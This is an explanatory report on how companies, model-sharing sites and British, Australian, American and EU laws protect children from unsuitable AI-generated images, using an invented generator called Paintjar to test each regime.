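Other companies use different protections. Grok has a Kids Mode, but Common Sense Media's testers found that its website did not check ages. Midjourney's 2025 terms set a minimum age of 13, and its guidelines barred adult content and gore for everyone. Applying the same rules to everyone avoids the need to identify children, but it gives them no stricter protection than adults. Meta said in October 2025 that its AI's replies to teenagers would follow PG-13 film standards. Apple launched Image Playground in December 2024 with only cartoon and illustration styles, and parents can block image creation in Screen Time. Limiting styles makes sense for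 younger children because it makes photorealistic nudity or gore much less likely, whatever the child types.

### Who is responsible on a model-sharing site?

None of these account settings applies to a model that a teenager downloads. Civitai is a major source of such models. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 232,164 items published there between November 2022 and January 2025. About 94% were adapters, which work only with a base model, usually one made by someone else, and only 4% were complete models. Around 15% of the adapters reproduced the likeness of particular people.

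Users also pay others to make new adapters. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined Civitai's "bounties", which are paid requests to other users, and found that most were for adapters. An adapter is more useful than a picture because anyone who has the file can make more images of the same kind.

A sexual image of a real teenager could therefore involve a base model from one company, an adapter from an anonymous hobbyist and a website run by a third party. It could even involve two adapters that their makers intended for separate purposes:

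W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

Someone could make sexual images of a 16-year-old by combining two adapters, the small files that customize an image generator. The teenager might have trained one on selfies to make cartoon avatars, and the other might come from someone who makes pornography of fictional adults. *LoRAShield* (2025) warns that people can misuse any innocent adapter in this way, and proposes editing adapters so that they resist misuse once shared. The person who combines the files is the most clearly to blame, but that person may be another child, or impossible to trace.

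The base model's developer can make misuse harder before release, but cannot see or recall copies afterwards. The adapter's maker knows what the training pictures showed, but usually has no control over what others add. The host can inspect files, remove them and restrict who sees them, so it is the most practical party to give a continuing duty. If the host also generates images on its own servers, it can check the prompt, the combination of adapters and the resulting image, so it has little excuse for doing less than any other image service.

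Even a diligent host has limited control over a model once it is public. Civitai prohibited sexually explicit images of identifiable people, so *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) had to rely on warning signs in models' names, tags and descriptions to find those meant for making such images. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) traced 1,451 models that 4chan users had shared for generating sexual images. Nearly all the links led to a single archive, and almost every model there had first appeared on Civitai or Hugging Face, another large hosting site. The original site had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once, but they could still be downloaded. Checking models before publication would therefore do more good than removing them after complaints.

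Responsibility is easier to assign when an app offers children a ready-made combination of base model and adapter. The company behind the app chose both parts and can test them together before any child uses them. Children and parents cannot do that, and the makers of the parts may not know the app exists.

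## What do the British and Australian children's design codes require?

Both codes regulate what an online service does with children's personal data. They apply most clearly when a child uploads a photo or a generator builds a profile of the child's tastes, and much less clearly when a model makes an unsuitable image from a harmless text prompt. Companies have been expected to follow the British Children's Code since September 2021. Australia's code was still a draft at the start of December 2026.

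### What legal force the Children's Code has

Parliament required the Code in section 123 of the Data Protection Act 2018, and the ICO issued it in August 2020. It is guidance on existing law, mainly the UK GDPR, Britain's general law on personal data. As the law firm Stevens & Bolton points out, the Code creates no legal obligations of its own. The ICO therefore can't fine a company just for departing from it, and has to find a breach of the UK GDPR or of the related rules on cookies and marketing. For serious breaches of the UK GDPR's principles, the maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

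Even so, the Code carries more weight than ordinary advice. The ICO must take it into account when judging whether a service has complied with data protection law, and courts must do the same where it is relevant. According to the Code's full text, the ICO's *Age appropriate design*, a company that ignores the standards will probably find it harder to show that it uses children's data fairly. A company with well-documented reasons for its approach is more likely to get time to fix any problems.

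The Code covers online services that process personal data and are "likely to be accessed by children", including services designed for adults. The ICO reads "likely" as more probable than not. It considers whether the service appeals to children and what the company does to keep them out. A service meets the test if children already form a substantial group of its users. A company that believes the Code does not apply to it should record why, using evidence such as market research or data on who uses similar services, and reconsider if it finds that a significant number of children use its service.

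The provider of a general-purpose image generator would struggle to argue that the British code doesn't apply to it. Surveys show that many British children edit pictures with AI, and the ICO expects companies to consider this kind of evidence, even though it doesn't prove that children use any particular product. The code also covers free services and foreign ones offered to people in the UK. The provider of a generator made for pornography should keep children out instead of making it child-friendly.

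The Code applies to little of what happens when a teenager downloads a model and runs it at home. The download site may hold data about the teenager, but the model's developer doesn't receive the prompts or the pictures.

### Nine standards applied to one generator

Paintjar is an invented general-purpose image generator. Anyone who enters a birth date that makes them 13 or older can open an account, create images from text, edit uploaded photos and save favourite styles. Paintjar also uses the pictures each user keeps to tailor later images. All 15 standards apply to it where relevant, but nine matter most.

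The best interests of the child must be a primary consideration in Paintjar's design. The company can still make money, though the ICO thinks commercial interests are unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy. Paintjar may also have to weigh one child's interests against another's. A 14-year-old may enjoy turning a class photo into a cartoon, while a classmate in the photo may not want an image company to have a picture of their face. Paintjar could reasonably let under-18s restyle a whole photo but not change anybody's body or clothing.

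Much of this weighing belongs in a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of what a service does with data, what could go wrong and how to reduce the risk. Paintjar must complete one before launch and another before any significant change in how it uses data, such as adding photo uploads. It must consider whether its use of data could cause, permit or contribute to harms including sexual exploitation, low self-esteem and "access to harmful or inappropriate content". A small chance of serious harm can count as a high risk. If Paintjar can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the ICO before going ahead. The ICO expects larger companies to consult children or parents in most cases.

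The Code sets no maximum rate of unsafe images. But Paintjar could hardly judge how likely unsuitable images are without testing its system on typical children's prompts, with and without saved styles. If the ICO insisted on such tests, companies would have to produce the missing measurements of accidental exposure. They might not publish the results, since the Code treats publication only as good practice.

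Under the Code's standard on age-appropriate application, Paintjar can either establish users' ages with a certainty that matches the risks or apply the Code's protections to everyone, which would be simpler. The ICO accepts self-declared ages for low-risk uses of data, but using photos of faces and profiling someone's tastes are probably not low-risk, so a typed birth date is a weak reason to treat a user as an adult. Paintjar could pay for a third-party age check or estimate age from behaviour, but it should avoid making formal identity documents the only option, since some children have none. It also can't reuse data from an age check for advertising.

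Settings must default to high privacy unless the company can show a compelling reason for a different default, and any optional use of a child's data, including personalization, must stay off until the child turns it on. On a child's account, Paintjar would therefore start with pictures private and without learning the child's tastes. The company also couldn't train its models on the child's photos by default. OpenAI by default can use conversations from teenagers with linked accounts to improve its models, which looks hard to reconcile with this standard if that default also applies in Britain. If several people share a device, Paintjar should offer separate profiles whenever possible so that a child doesn't inherit an adult's privacy settings.

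Data minimization means collecting only what each feature needs, and only while the child is knowingly using it. The Code gives the example of a music service in which search, recommendations and sharing each require different data. Paintjar needs a child's photo while it makes an edit, but it doesn't need to keep a permanent copy or build a reusable model of the child's face. A child who wants to edit one photo shouldn't have to let Paintjar learn their tastes.

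A style that a child chooses by name is only a setting, but inferring a child's tastes from the pictures they keep, as Paintjar does, probably counts as profiling. Profiling must be off by default, with a separate switch for each purpose. A company may use a profile to suggest content to children only if it has measures to keep harmful content away from them. So if a 13-year-old keeps a lot of horror pictures, Paintjar needs to limit how frightening its suggestions become or stop personalizing them.

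The standard on detrimental use covers more than profiling, barring any use of children's data that is obviously harmful to their wellbeing or conflicts with industry codes, other regulations or government advice. If a girl often asks for pictures about dieting, Paintjar shouldn't use that history to suggest styles with extremely thin bodies. It should also avoid using her data to keep her on the service, for example by offering personalized rewards for making pictures every day.

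Nudge techniques are design tricks that steer users toward the company's preferred choice. Paintjar may not use them to get more data from children or weaken their privacy. A large green button for uploading a selfie beside a small-print option to decline would clearly break this rule, and so would a sign-up form with an older age already selected.

Paintjar must give children prominent online tools to report concerns and to see, correct or delete their data. Teenagers aged 13 to 15 should be able to use these tools without an adult. The company normally has a month to respond to a data request. It would be sensible to also let people without an account use the tools, because a classmate in an uploaded photo has rights over that photo too.

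The ICO can ask Paintjar to demonstrate all of this. The Code mentions impact assessments, policies, training records and records of data processing, but it doesn't require a separate file for each standard. The table suggests what evidence would be convincing.

| Standard | Proof Paintjar could keep |
|---|---|
| Best interests | Written reasons for its rules on children's accounts and photos of other people |
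| Impact assessment | The dated assessment, image test results and comments from children and parents |
| Age-appropriate application | Reasons for choosing its age check, with known error rates |
| Detrimental use | A list of the codes and official advice it checked, and what it changed as a result |
| Default settings | Screenshots of a new child account after each update |
| Data minimization | A list of the data each feature uses, with deletion dates |
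| Profiling | Results from child test accounts with profiling on and off |
| Nudge techniques | Designs of the sign-up, upload and privacy screens |
| Online tools | A log of complaints and requests, with response times |

### Does the Code reach a harmless prompt?

Suppose a 13-year-old logs in to Paintjar, types "a girl at the beach" and gets a sexualized image of an invented person. The account details and the prompt are the child's personal data, but the image contains no information about a real girl. The ICO states in the Code that it "does not regulate content". The image alone therefore breaks no standard, and any case against Paintjar has to be about how it used the child's data or prepared for the risk.

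If Paintjar's profile of the child pushed the picture toward a sexual style, the profiling standard is the obvious one to apply. The ICO holds companies responsible for content they serve to children based on the children's data, and more responsible than for content a child searched for. But if Paintjar sent the prompt to the model without using the profile, the child's data made no difference, and an adult could have got the same picture from the same words. The Code's discussion of content mostly concerns material that other people made and a company recommended, so it doesn't fit well with an image that the company's own model makes on request.

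Without personalization, the best route is probably standard 6, which requires companies to uphold their published policies. If Paintjar tells users its content is suitable for 13-year-olds, it must have systems to ensure this. If those systems are inadequate, its collection of the child's data may be unfair and so breach the UK GDPR. One bad picture wouldn't prove that, but a prompt that kept producing such pictures after parents complained might. Unfortunately, the child's protection then depends on the company's marketing, because a provider that promises safe images for teenagers takes on a heavier duty than one that only warns that its filters are imperfect.

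The impact assessment standard applies regardless of what Paintjar promised, because inappropriate content is on the Code's list of risks. If the company never considered unsuitable images, or found a high risk and launched without consulting the ICO, it had failed this standard before the child typed anything. But a careful assessment that found a very low risk and described good filters would probably meet the standard, even though the child saw the picture.

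The case is much stronger if the 13-year-old uploads a school portrait, asks to be shown at the beach and gets a sexualized picture, because Paintjar has used a real child's data to make it. The standards on best interests and detrimental use then apply directly, as does the legal requirement to use data fairly. The Code therefore protects children who appear in generated pictures better than children who only see them.

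### The 2025 Act and the ICO's new guidance

Section 81 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added part of the Code's approach to the UK GDPR by amending Article 25, which requires organisations to build data protection into their products. LegalVision's *GDPR and Child Protection* explains that since 5 February 2026, providers of online services likely to be accessed by children have had to take account of "children's higher protection matters". These are how best to protect and support children who use the service, children's lower awareness of data risks and of their rights, and their different needs at different ages.

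The ICO updated its guidance in May 2026 to cover the duty. According to the ICO's *What should our general approach be to handling children's personal information?*, a company that already conforms to the Code is likely to comply. Paintjar would therefore have little extra work, but the duty is now in the statute, so the ICO would have a stronger case against Paintjar if it ignored children's needs. Article 25 probably doesn't create a general duty to keep content suitable, because it concerns measures that put data protection principles into effect, although the words "how children can best be protected and supported" are broad enough to include protection from unsuitable pictures.

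The ICO also advises companies to consider their duties under the Online Safety Act alongside data protection law. This is sensible for an image generator because the same tests of children's accounts could inform both risk assessments.

The Code itself has not changed. The law firm A&O Shearman expects revisions later and notes in *ICO updates guidance on using children's information* that any update must go before Parliament. It also reports that the ICO is preparing a statutory code on AI, which will include good practice on children's data. The new code would be a good place to explain how the duties apply to generated images, since the Children's Code predates today's generators.

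### Would stronger enforcement be enough?

The charity 5Rights Foundation argues in *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms* that the existing Code can already deal with AI if the ICO enforces all 15 standards. It says many AI harms begin with data. Services collect too much of it, profile children, encourage emotional dependence and choose weak default settings, all of which the Code covers. 5Rights wants the ICO to publish a plan for enforcing the whole Code instead of pursuing a few standards at a time.

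The charity also states that no service has fully complied with the Code. It cites a progress update in which, by its account, the ICO had not yet confirmed any service as fully compliant. This is weaker evidence, because a company may comply without the ICO having checked every standard. It does suggest that the ICO has not tested the whole Code on any service, so no example yet supports the charity's claim that full enforcement would protect children from AI harms.

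The Code's text supports the objection that data law is poorly suited to regulating harmful content. A company could collect almost no personal data, keep no history and still run a model that often produces sexualized images from harmless prompts. It would do well on data minimization and profiling but fail to protect the children who used it. The ICO also has no standard of its own for how explicit or frightening an image may be, and it says it is not an expert on children's health and wellbeing.

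The Code partly addresses this by relying on other bodies' standards. When a company promotes content to children, the ICO expects it to treat material as harmful if film classifiers, game ratings or official health advice already do. The ICO also says the Code shouldn't prevent companies from using personal data to protect children from online harms, provided they meet the usual legal requirements. Paintjar could therefore review a sample of images from children's accounts, with suitable safeguards, without breaching the rule on data minimization.

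5Rights has the better argument on uploaded photos, saved preferences and default settings, where the company's use of data contributes directly to the risk. Its main example, reports of people using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material, also supports using data law when the pictures show real children. Its argument is much weaker for harmless text prompts. Full enforcement would make companies assess the risk that such prompts produce unsuitable images and keep any promises they made about it, but a child could still see those images even if a company did both.

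### Australia's Children's Online Privacy Code

Australia's code will have more direct legal force. A 2024 Act requires the national privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), to write it. The OAIC published a draft on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 5 June. At the start of December, the OAIC's *Children's Online Privacy Code* still gave 10 December as the deadline for registering the final version. The draft left the start date blank, and Gilbert + Tobin's *Exposure Draft of Children's Online Privacy Code released* (2026) said the length of any transition period was also uncertain. The details below come from the draft and may change.

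The code will cover social media, messaging and similar services, and a broad category of websites and apps called "designated internet services". A service in one of these groups falls under the code if children are likely to use it or if it is mainly about children's activities. An internet-connected baby monitor, for example, is covered even though its users are parents. Health services are exempt.

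Australia's draft Children's Online Privacy Code doesn't name AI, but an image generator that delivers pictures online would probably be a designated internet service. ACCAN's *Exposure Draft of the Privacy (Children's Online Privacy) Code 2026* (2026), a consumer group's submission, asked the regulator to include AI systems explicitly. This would be worthwhile because it would leave providers less room to argue about whether the rules apply to them.

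Many of the proposed rules resemble Britain's, as Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *OAIC's Children's Online Privacy Exposure Draft* notes. For instance, a company must take reasonable steps to establish users' ages unless it gives everyone the same protections. The table shows the differences that matter most for a generator, based on the OAIC's *Privacy (Children's Online Privacy) Code 2026* and the British Code.

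| | Britain | Australian draft |
|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | Guidance that the regulator and courts must take into account | Binding rules, with civil penalties available |
| Best interests | A primary consideration in design | A condition for collecting a child's data, with some exceptions |
| Age at which a child can usually consent | 13 | 15 |
| Impact assessments | Publishing them is good practice | The company must publish a register of them |
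| Unsuitable content | Covered by the standards on profiling and published policies | No equivalent standards |

In Australia, Paintjar would probably need a parent's consent to use a 14-year-old's saved pictures to learn the child's tastes. It would have to take reasonable steps to check that the adult was responsible for the child, explain the arrangement to the child and ask for consent again within 12 months. It couldn't combine this request with one for permission to train its models. These rules would prevent a child from giving away years of data with one tap, but they could lead parents to approve repeated requests without reading them.

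The draft also lets children ask a company to destroy information it holds about them, and the company would usually have to do so within 30 days. Children who don't use the company's service would have this right too, so a teenager could ask Paintjar to destroy a photo that a classmate had uploaded. The draft doesn't specify what should happen if the company has already trained a model on the photo.

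Some lawyers think the draft requires too much. Allens' *Draft Children's Online Privacy Code* (2026) argues that it goes well beyond existing privacy principles and would require many services to change fundamentally for all their users. Privacy World's *Australia's Exposure Draft Children's Online Privacy Code* (2026) adds that many older children may like a tailored service, which they would no longer get by default. For an image generator, that loss seems small, because a 17-year-old could still turn personalization on, and the model can draw a castle without any information about the person who asked for it.

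The draft would do less than the British Code when a harmless prompt produces a sexualized picture. A company's impact assessment must cover the risk of harm from its handling of children's data, but the draft doesn't list inappropriate content among those harms. Privacy World reports, however, that the regulator's explanatory notes make child exploitation risks a factor in assessing a child's best interests. The OAIC could argue that collecting children's prompts isn't in their best interests if a service keeps answering them with sexual images. That would be a reasonable argument against a company that knew about the problem and did nothing, but it would require a very broad reading of a rule about collecting data.

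## Which American design codes apply, and do they survive in court?

At least five American states have passed design codes, and a large stand-alone image generator probably falls under most of them. In California, where the litigation has gone furthest, judges have blocked a requirement to assess whether children might see harmful content, which is the duty that matters most for accidental exposure. They have also blocked several limits on the use of children's data, but they did so because the wording was vague, which legislators could fix.

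### Which services the codes cover

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 is modeled on the British Children's Code. It applies to for-profit companies that do business in the state, collect personal information, pass a threshold for revenue or for the amount of data they handle, and offer a service "likely to be accessed by children" under 18. A service meets that last condition if it passes any one of six tests, according to *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. For example, it is enough that a significant number of children routinely use the service, or that it has features known to interest children, such as games and cartoons.

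Paintjar, the invented image generator, would probably meet this definition once it grew large enough, since about four in ten American teenagers make images with AI. A hobbyist who gives away a model for people to run at home would not, because the hobbyist has no revenue and collects no data.

Maryland's Kids Code of 2024 has a similar test, but coverage in Vermont and Nebraska depends on how a company earns its money. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AADC Comparison Chart Nebraska vs. Vermont* (2025) notes that Nebraska's original law covered only businesses that earned at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data, which could exclude many subscription services. Nebraska has since dropped that condition. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb, its code has applied since 17 July 2026 to companies that earn most of their revenue from online services and meet the other thresholds.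 The code therefore probably excluded large subscription image generators for its first six months but probably covers them now.

Vermont's law also covers only companies that earn most of their revenue from online services. Its threshold for child users is very low, and Loeb & Loeb (2026) think the law applies even if only 2% of a company's audience is under 18. Apple earns most of its revenue from devices, so it might not be covered by either law, even though its Image Playground does much the same as Paintjar.

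In February 2026, South Carolina became the fifth state with a design code. According to the law firm Baird Holm, its law requires social media developers to let minors or their parents turn off messages, comments and recommendation algorithms. Those duties would have little effect on an image generator that only returns pictures to the person who requested them, but they could affect one with a public gallery.

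| State | Position in early December 2026 | Is a large stand-alone generator covered? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Partly blocked, with the case back in the trial court at last report | Yes |
| Maryland | In force while a lawsuit continues | Probably |
| Nebraska | In force since January, with enforcement from July | Probably, since the July amendment |
| South Carolina | In force since February, with a lawsuit pending but no injunction by June | Unclear |
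| Vermont | Starts on 1 January 2027, with no lawsuit by mid-July | Probably |

A service can be covered by these codes without having to keep its images suitable for minors. Ungovr's *Nebraska*, a legal tracker's summary of that state's code, lists requirements for user controls, high-privacy defaults, and limits on addictive design and targeted advertising. Vermont's Act creates a duty of care toward minors, but the content a minor views cannot by itself prove a breach. Vermont's code may still be the most effective within its scope, because individuals as well as the attorney general can sue under it, according to Reed Smith, another law firm.

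### How the California case unfolded

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued California in December 2022, before the Act took effect. It brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a law as written instead of objecting to how the state applied it to one company. It argued mainly that the Act violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and also that federal law overrode the Act. In September 2023 the trial judge blocked the entire Act.

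The Supreme Court then made facial challenges harder to win. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it told lower courts to consider everything a law applies to and strike it down only if the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. The Ninth Circuit applied that test six weeks later in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024). The judges kept the block on the Act's impact assessments because every covered company had to write one and each would raise the same free speech problem. They sent most of the other disputed duties back to the trial court, since the trial judge had mainly considered social media companies.

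NetChoice then argued more broadly that the entire Act regulates speech, because deciding whether a service is "likely to be accessed by children" requires looking at its content. The trial judge agreed in March 2025 and blocked the whole Act again. A year later the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument, at least on the evidence so far. Children can also use ride-hailing, ticketing and payment apps, and a company can often tell from audience data, without examining content, that many children use its service.

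The two appeals left the Act's main duties in this position:

| Duty | Position after March 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks, including harmful content | Blocked | Free speech |
| Limit profiling and the collection and use of children's data | Blocked | Vague wording |
| Avoid manipulative design, known as dark patterns | Blocked | Vague wording |
| Estimate users' ages or protect everyone as a child | Block lifted | Too little evidence to strike it down |
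| Set high-privacy defaults | Block lifted | No separate ground for blocking it |

Even the duties in the last two rows may not become enforceable soon. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that California previously agreed to a temporary stay of enforcement when NetChoice renewed its challenge. The trial court must also decide whether the rest of the Act can stand without a provision that gave companies 90 days to fix violations. That provision was blocked along with the impact assessments. If legislators would not have passed the Act without the provision, the court could block the valid duties too.

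The maximum penalty is $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, so a negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost Paintjar $25 million.

### Why duties on "harmful" content fared worst

The blocked impact assessment had eight parts. In the first, a company had to assess whether its product's design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content". The company then had to make a timed plan to reduce the risks it found before any child used the product.

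California argued that this requirement was about managing data. The Ninth Circuit replied that a company can't estimate how likely children are to see harmful material without first deciding what is harmful. In the court's example, a pupil researches eating disorders for school and is then shown more on the subject, and someone has to judge whether the extra material would hurt the pupil. The Act would have made every company give the state its opinion on such questions, then restrict whatever it had called harmful. The judges treated this as forced speech combined with censorship by proxy, so they applied strict scrutiny, which requires the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling aim. They thought the state could instead have encouraged voluntary filters, educated families or relied on existing criminal law.

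This reasoning makes it harder to use American law to deal with harmless prompts. The most useful duty would be to test generators on typical children's prompts, but a company can't score such a test without defining "unsuitable". Paintjar might have a stronger free speech claim than a social network, because its pictures come from its own model rather than from users. That assumes a model's output counts as speech, which is not settled. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech.

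The judges said that a duty to measure and disclose certain other risks might be acceptable. They did not decide whether a narrower assessment of how a product handles children's sensitive data would survive. A state could perhaps make Paintjar assess how it stores children's faces, but not whether its beach pictures are too sexual.

The limits on data failed because they depended on phrases the Act did not define, such as "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being and "the best interests of children". California gave clear examples of harm, such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser, but the Ninth Circuit was more concerned about less clear ones, such as sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings. A family court can work out what is best for one child from the facts of that child's life, but a company would have had to decide in advance what was best for every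 child who might use its product.

Legislators could avoid the problem with specific rules, such as requiring image generators to delete a child's uploaded photo within 30 days. The default settings duty has the same weakness, since it allows less private defaults only when there is a compelling reason that they are in "the best interests of children", and NetChoice could well challenge it next. The age estimation duty looks safer because it doesn't directly restrict any content, and a company can avoid it by giving every user the protections meant for children, much as in Britain.

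The trial judge blocked the duty to enforce published policies, which in Britain is the best route for a complaint about a harmless prompt. The 2026 appeal did not consider this duty, but the judges lifted everything in the injunction except the blocks on the data and dark-pattern rules, so the block on this duty appears to have been lifted too.

### What *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* allows

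In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Visitors must prove their age with government identification or a commercially reasonable method based on transaction records. The law covers material that is obscene for minors, meaning it appeals to sexual interest, is patently offensive for minors and has no serious value for them. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, an easier test than the one California's impact assessments failed, because minors have no right to see such material and it considered the burden on adults incidental.

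A state could very probably require the same checks for an image generator built for pornography. It could probably also require them for a separate sexual mode in a general service, such as Grok's "spicy" option, because the checks would block minors only from that mode.

The reasoning fits a general-purpose generator poorly. A 14-year-old has a right to make and see most of Paintjar's pictures, so an age check for the whole service would burden minors' lawful speech as well as adults'. The one-third threshold is also hard to apply to a service with no fixed stock of pictures. The ruling doesn't help states restrict violent pictures either. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, so a state can't simply regulate gory pictures as it does pornography.

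The reasoning in *Paxton* also would not cover many sexualized pictures. For example, the lingerie pictures from Adobe's school software were probably too mild to be obscene even for minors. *Paxton* therefore supports age checks for the material children are least likely to get by accident.

Some courts have ruled more favorably for states in social media cases. The Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio in June 2026, and Law360's *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law* reports a similar win for Georgia. In posts on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis argue that approval of age checks for pornography is spreading to ordinary websites, as they had warned. The Ninth Circuit read *Paxton* more narrowly, as a decision about checks that users must pass before seeing sexual material. A general-purpose generator may therefore face different limits in Georgia and California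 until the Supreme Court takes a suitable case.

### Uploaded photos and children under 13

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is less exposed to these disputes, but it protects only children under 13. It covers services directed at them and any other service whose operator actually knows a user is under 13. The operator must get a parent's verified consent before collecting personal information from the child. Since 2013, the Federal Trade Commission's rule has counted photos showing a child as personal information, so a drawing app for eight-year-olds needs consent before it accepts a selfie.

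The Commission amended the rule in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Personal information now includes biometric identifiers that can be used to recognize someone, such as faceprints and facial templates. A generator that turns a child's selfie into a reusable template for later pictures would probably be collecting a biometric identifier. It is less clear whether an adapter trained on the child's face counts, because it is meant to reproduce the face, not recognize it.

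Two other changes matter as much for uploads. First, a company now needs separate consent to disclose a child's information to third parties unless the disclosure is integral to the service, and the Commission said that disclosure to train AI is not. The app could send a selfie to an outside model provider to make the requested picture, but the provider couldn't add it to a training set without that separate consent. Second, companies can't keep children's information indefinitely and must have a written policy on how long they keep it.

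COPPA protects only the child who provides the information, which is its largest gap. If a 14-year-old uploads a photo of a nine-year-old brother, the company has collected nothing from a child under 13, so no parent has to consent. The rule also does not restrict unsuitable images generated from text prompts.

### Age signals from phones and app stores

A service such as Paintjar that asks only for a birth date may not know that it has users under 13. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will make it harder for such a service to claim that it didn't know. As enacted in 2025, the Act requires the operating system to ask for the user's age when someone sets up a device. Apps then receive one of four age ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. Developers must request the age range when a user downloads and opens an app, and the Act treats them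 as knowing the range they receive.

If Paintjar's app received an "under 13" signal, it could hardly deny the knowledge that triggers COPPA. Age signals would also let the app apply stricter image filters to a 13-year-old from the first prompt, without asking for identification. But nobody checks the age entered at setup, and the signal may be wrong when a parent hands down an old phone. KQED's *AI Toy Ban, Age Gates* reports that major technology companies may try to block California's new child safety rules before they take effect.

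The privacy objection is that a modest age signal can grow into a general age gate. In July 2026, California legislators removed parts of a bill that would have expanded the state's law. According to *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law* (Alajaji, 2026), those parts could have worsened threats to speech, privacy and security for people who just wanted to browse the internet. A stricter Texas law requires app stores to stop minors from downloading apps without a parent's consent. The Supreme Court let Texas enforce it in July, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Lets Texas Age Verification Law Stand*. A minor in Texas would therefore need a parent's consent to download even an image generator with excellent filters.

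### Product design or speech?

NetChoice calls Maryland's law a "Speech Code" that would restrict speech, put cybersecurity at risk and replace parents. It prefers more resources for law enforcement and more safety education for parents. The security worry is reasonable where a law pushes companies to collect identity documents, but it is a weak objection to default settings or limits on how long a company keeps photos.

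Maryland's attorney general, quoted by MediaPost, describes the Kids Code as "a consumer protection law that regulates the conduct of companies". A federal judge refused to dismiss NetChoice's challenge to the code in November 2025, which means only that its claims could succeed if it proves them. The code stayed in force, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *NetChoice Challenge of Maryland Kids Code Moves Forward*. In July 2026 the judge let NetChoice add a claim that the code burdens trade between states because websites might have to collect data on where users live or apply Maryland's rules elsewhere, according to MLex's *NetChoice can add commerce clause claim in Maryland Kids Code challenge* (2026).

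Some opponents and supporters of California's Act are closer in their views than this suggests. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group, welcomed the end of the content assessments but said that privacy protections unrelated to content often don't violate the Constitution. In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, Johnson (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Act for Common Sense Media, sees the latest ruling as a guide to writing laws that survive court challenges.

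The states' argument is convincing for uploads, profiling and default settings, which a legislature can regulate regardless of what the pictures show. It is weaker for the pictures themselves, because retraining Paintjar's model so that "a girl at the beach" no longer produces a sexualized pose changes both the product's design and what it depicts. A state would have a stronger case if it required companies that advertise a generator as safe for children to prove it with tests, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

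## When do online safety and AI laws require protection from generated images?

British, Australian and EU laws all cover some generated images, but Australia's go furthest in protecting children who use stand-alone generators. Australia's laws cover pornography, violence and self-harm, even when only the child sees the picture, but the picture must be strong enough for an adults-only rating. In Britain, the main duty of a private generator is to check ages before it provides pornography. The EU's newest bans cover sexual images of identifiable people and child sexual abuse material. A mildly sexualized or moderately gory picture from a harmless prompt can fall outside all these rules.

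### How a generator comes under the UK's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 has no separate category for AI. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) explains that the Act covers a generator if it lets users share content with each other, searches more than one website or database, or can produce pornography. Sharing includes group chats in which several people use one chatbot, and libraries of chatbots that users have built for others to try.

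The UK's Online Safety Act requires services with sharing or search features to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. If children are likely to use them, these services must also protect children from certain lawful content, including pornography, encouragement of suicide or self-harm, and realistic depictions of serious violence. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, notes that these duties apply only to search and sharing services. A generator that the Act covers only because it can produce pornography has a much narrower duty. It must use highly effective age assurance, the British standard for age checks on the most harmful content, so that children can't normally see the pornography.

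A generator that does none of the three things is outside the Act. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explained this in December, and Ofcom (2026) repeated it on 3 February in an update on its investigation into X. Ofcom added that even when the Act covers a chatbot, much of what the chatbot makes may fall outside it. When a chatbot creates images without searching the internet, the Act generally covers them only if they are pornographic or "can be shared with other users of the chatbot".

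### A violent picture that only the child sees

A 13-year-old asks Paintjar, the fictional image generator, for a picture of the Battle of Hastings and gets a photorealistic scene of mutilated bodies. Whether the Act requires Paintjar to protect the child depends on features unrelated to how gory the picture is.

| What Paintjar does | Must it protect the child from this picture? |
|---|---|
| Returns pictures only to the person who asked, without searching the web | No |
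| Can also make pornography | No, it only has to check ages for the pornography |
| Searches several websites before drawing | Possibly |
| Has a public gallery, but the child's picture stays private | Unclear |
| Has a public gallery where another user posts the picture | Yes, if children are likely to use Paintjar |

Some newer generators search the web while they plan a picture. Ofcom's update implies that the Online Safety Act could cover the resulting image, but the duties concern content that people encounter in or through search results, and a newly generated picture isn't obviously a search result. If it counts as one, the Act covers a battle scene when the generator first looks up Norman armour, but not an identical scene made without a search.

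The doubt about the gallery comes partly from Ofcom's wording. The main text of its update refers to images that users can share, but a note at the end refers to content "shared by users with each other". *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, also questions whether the output of a chatbot that the provider controls is regulated content, even on a service where users share things. Parents couldn't rely on the Act to cover images their child never shared.

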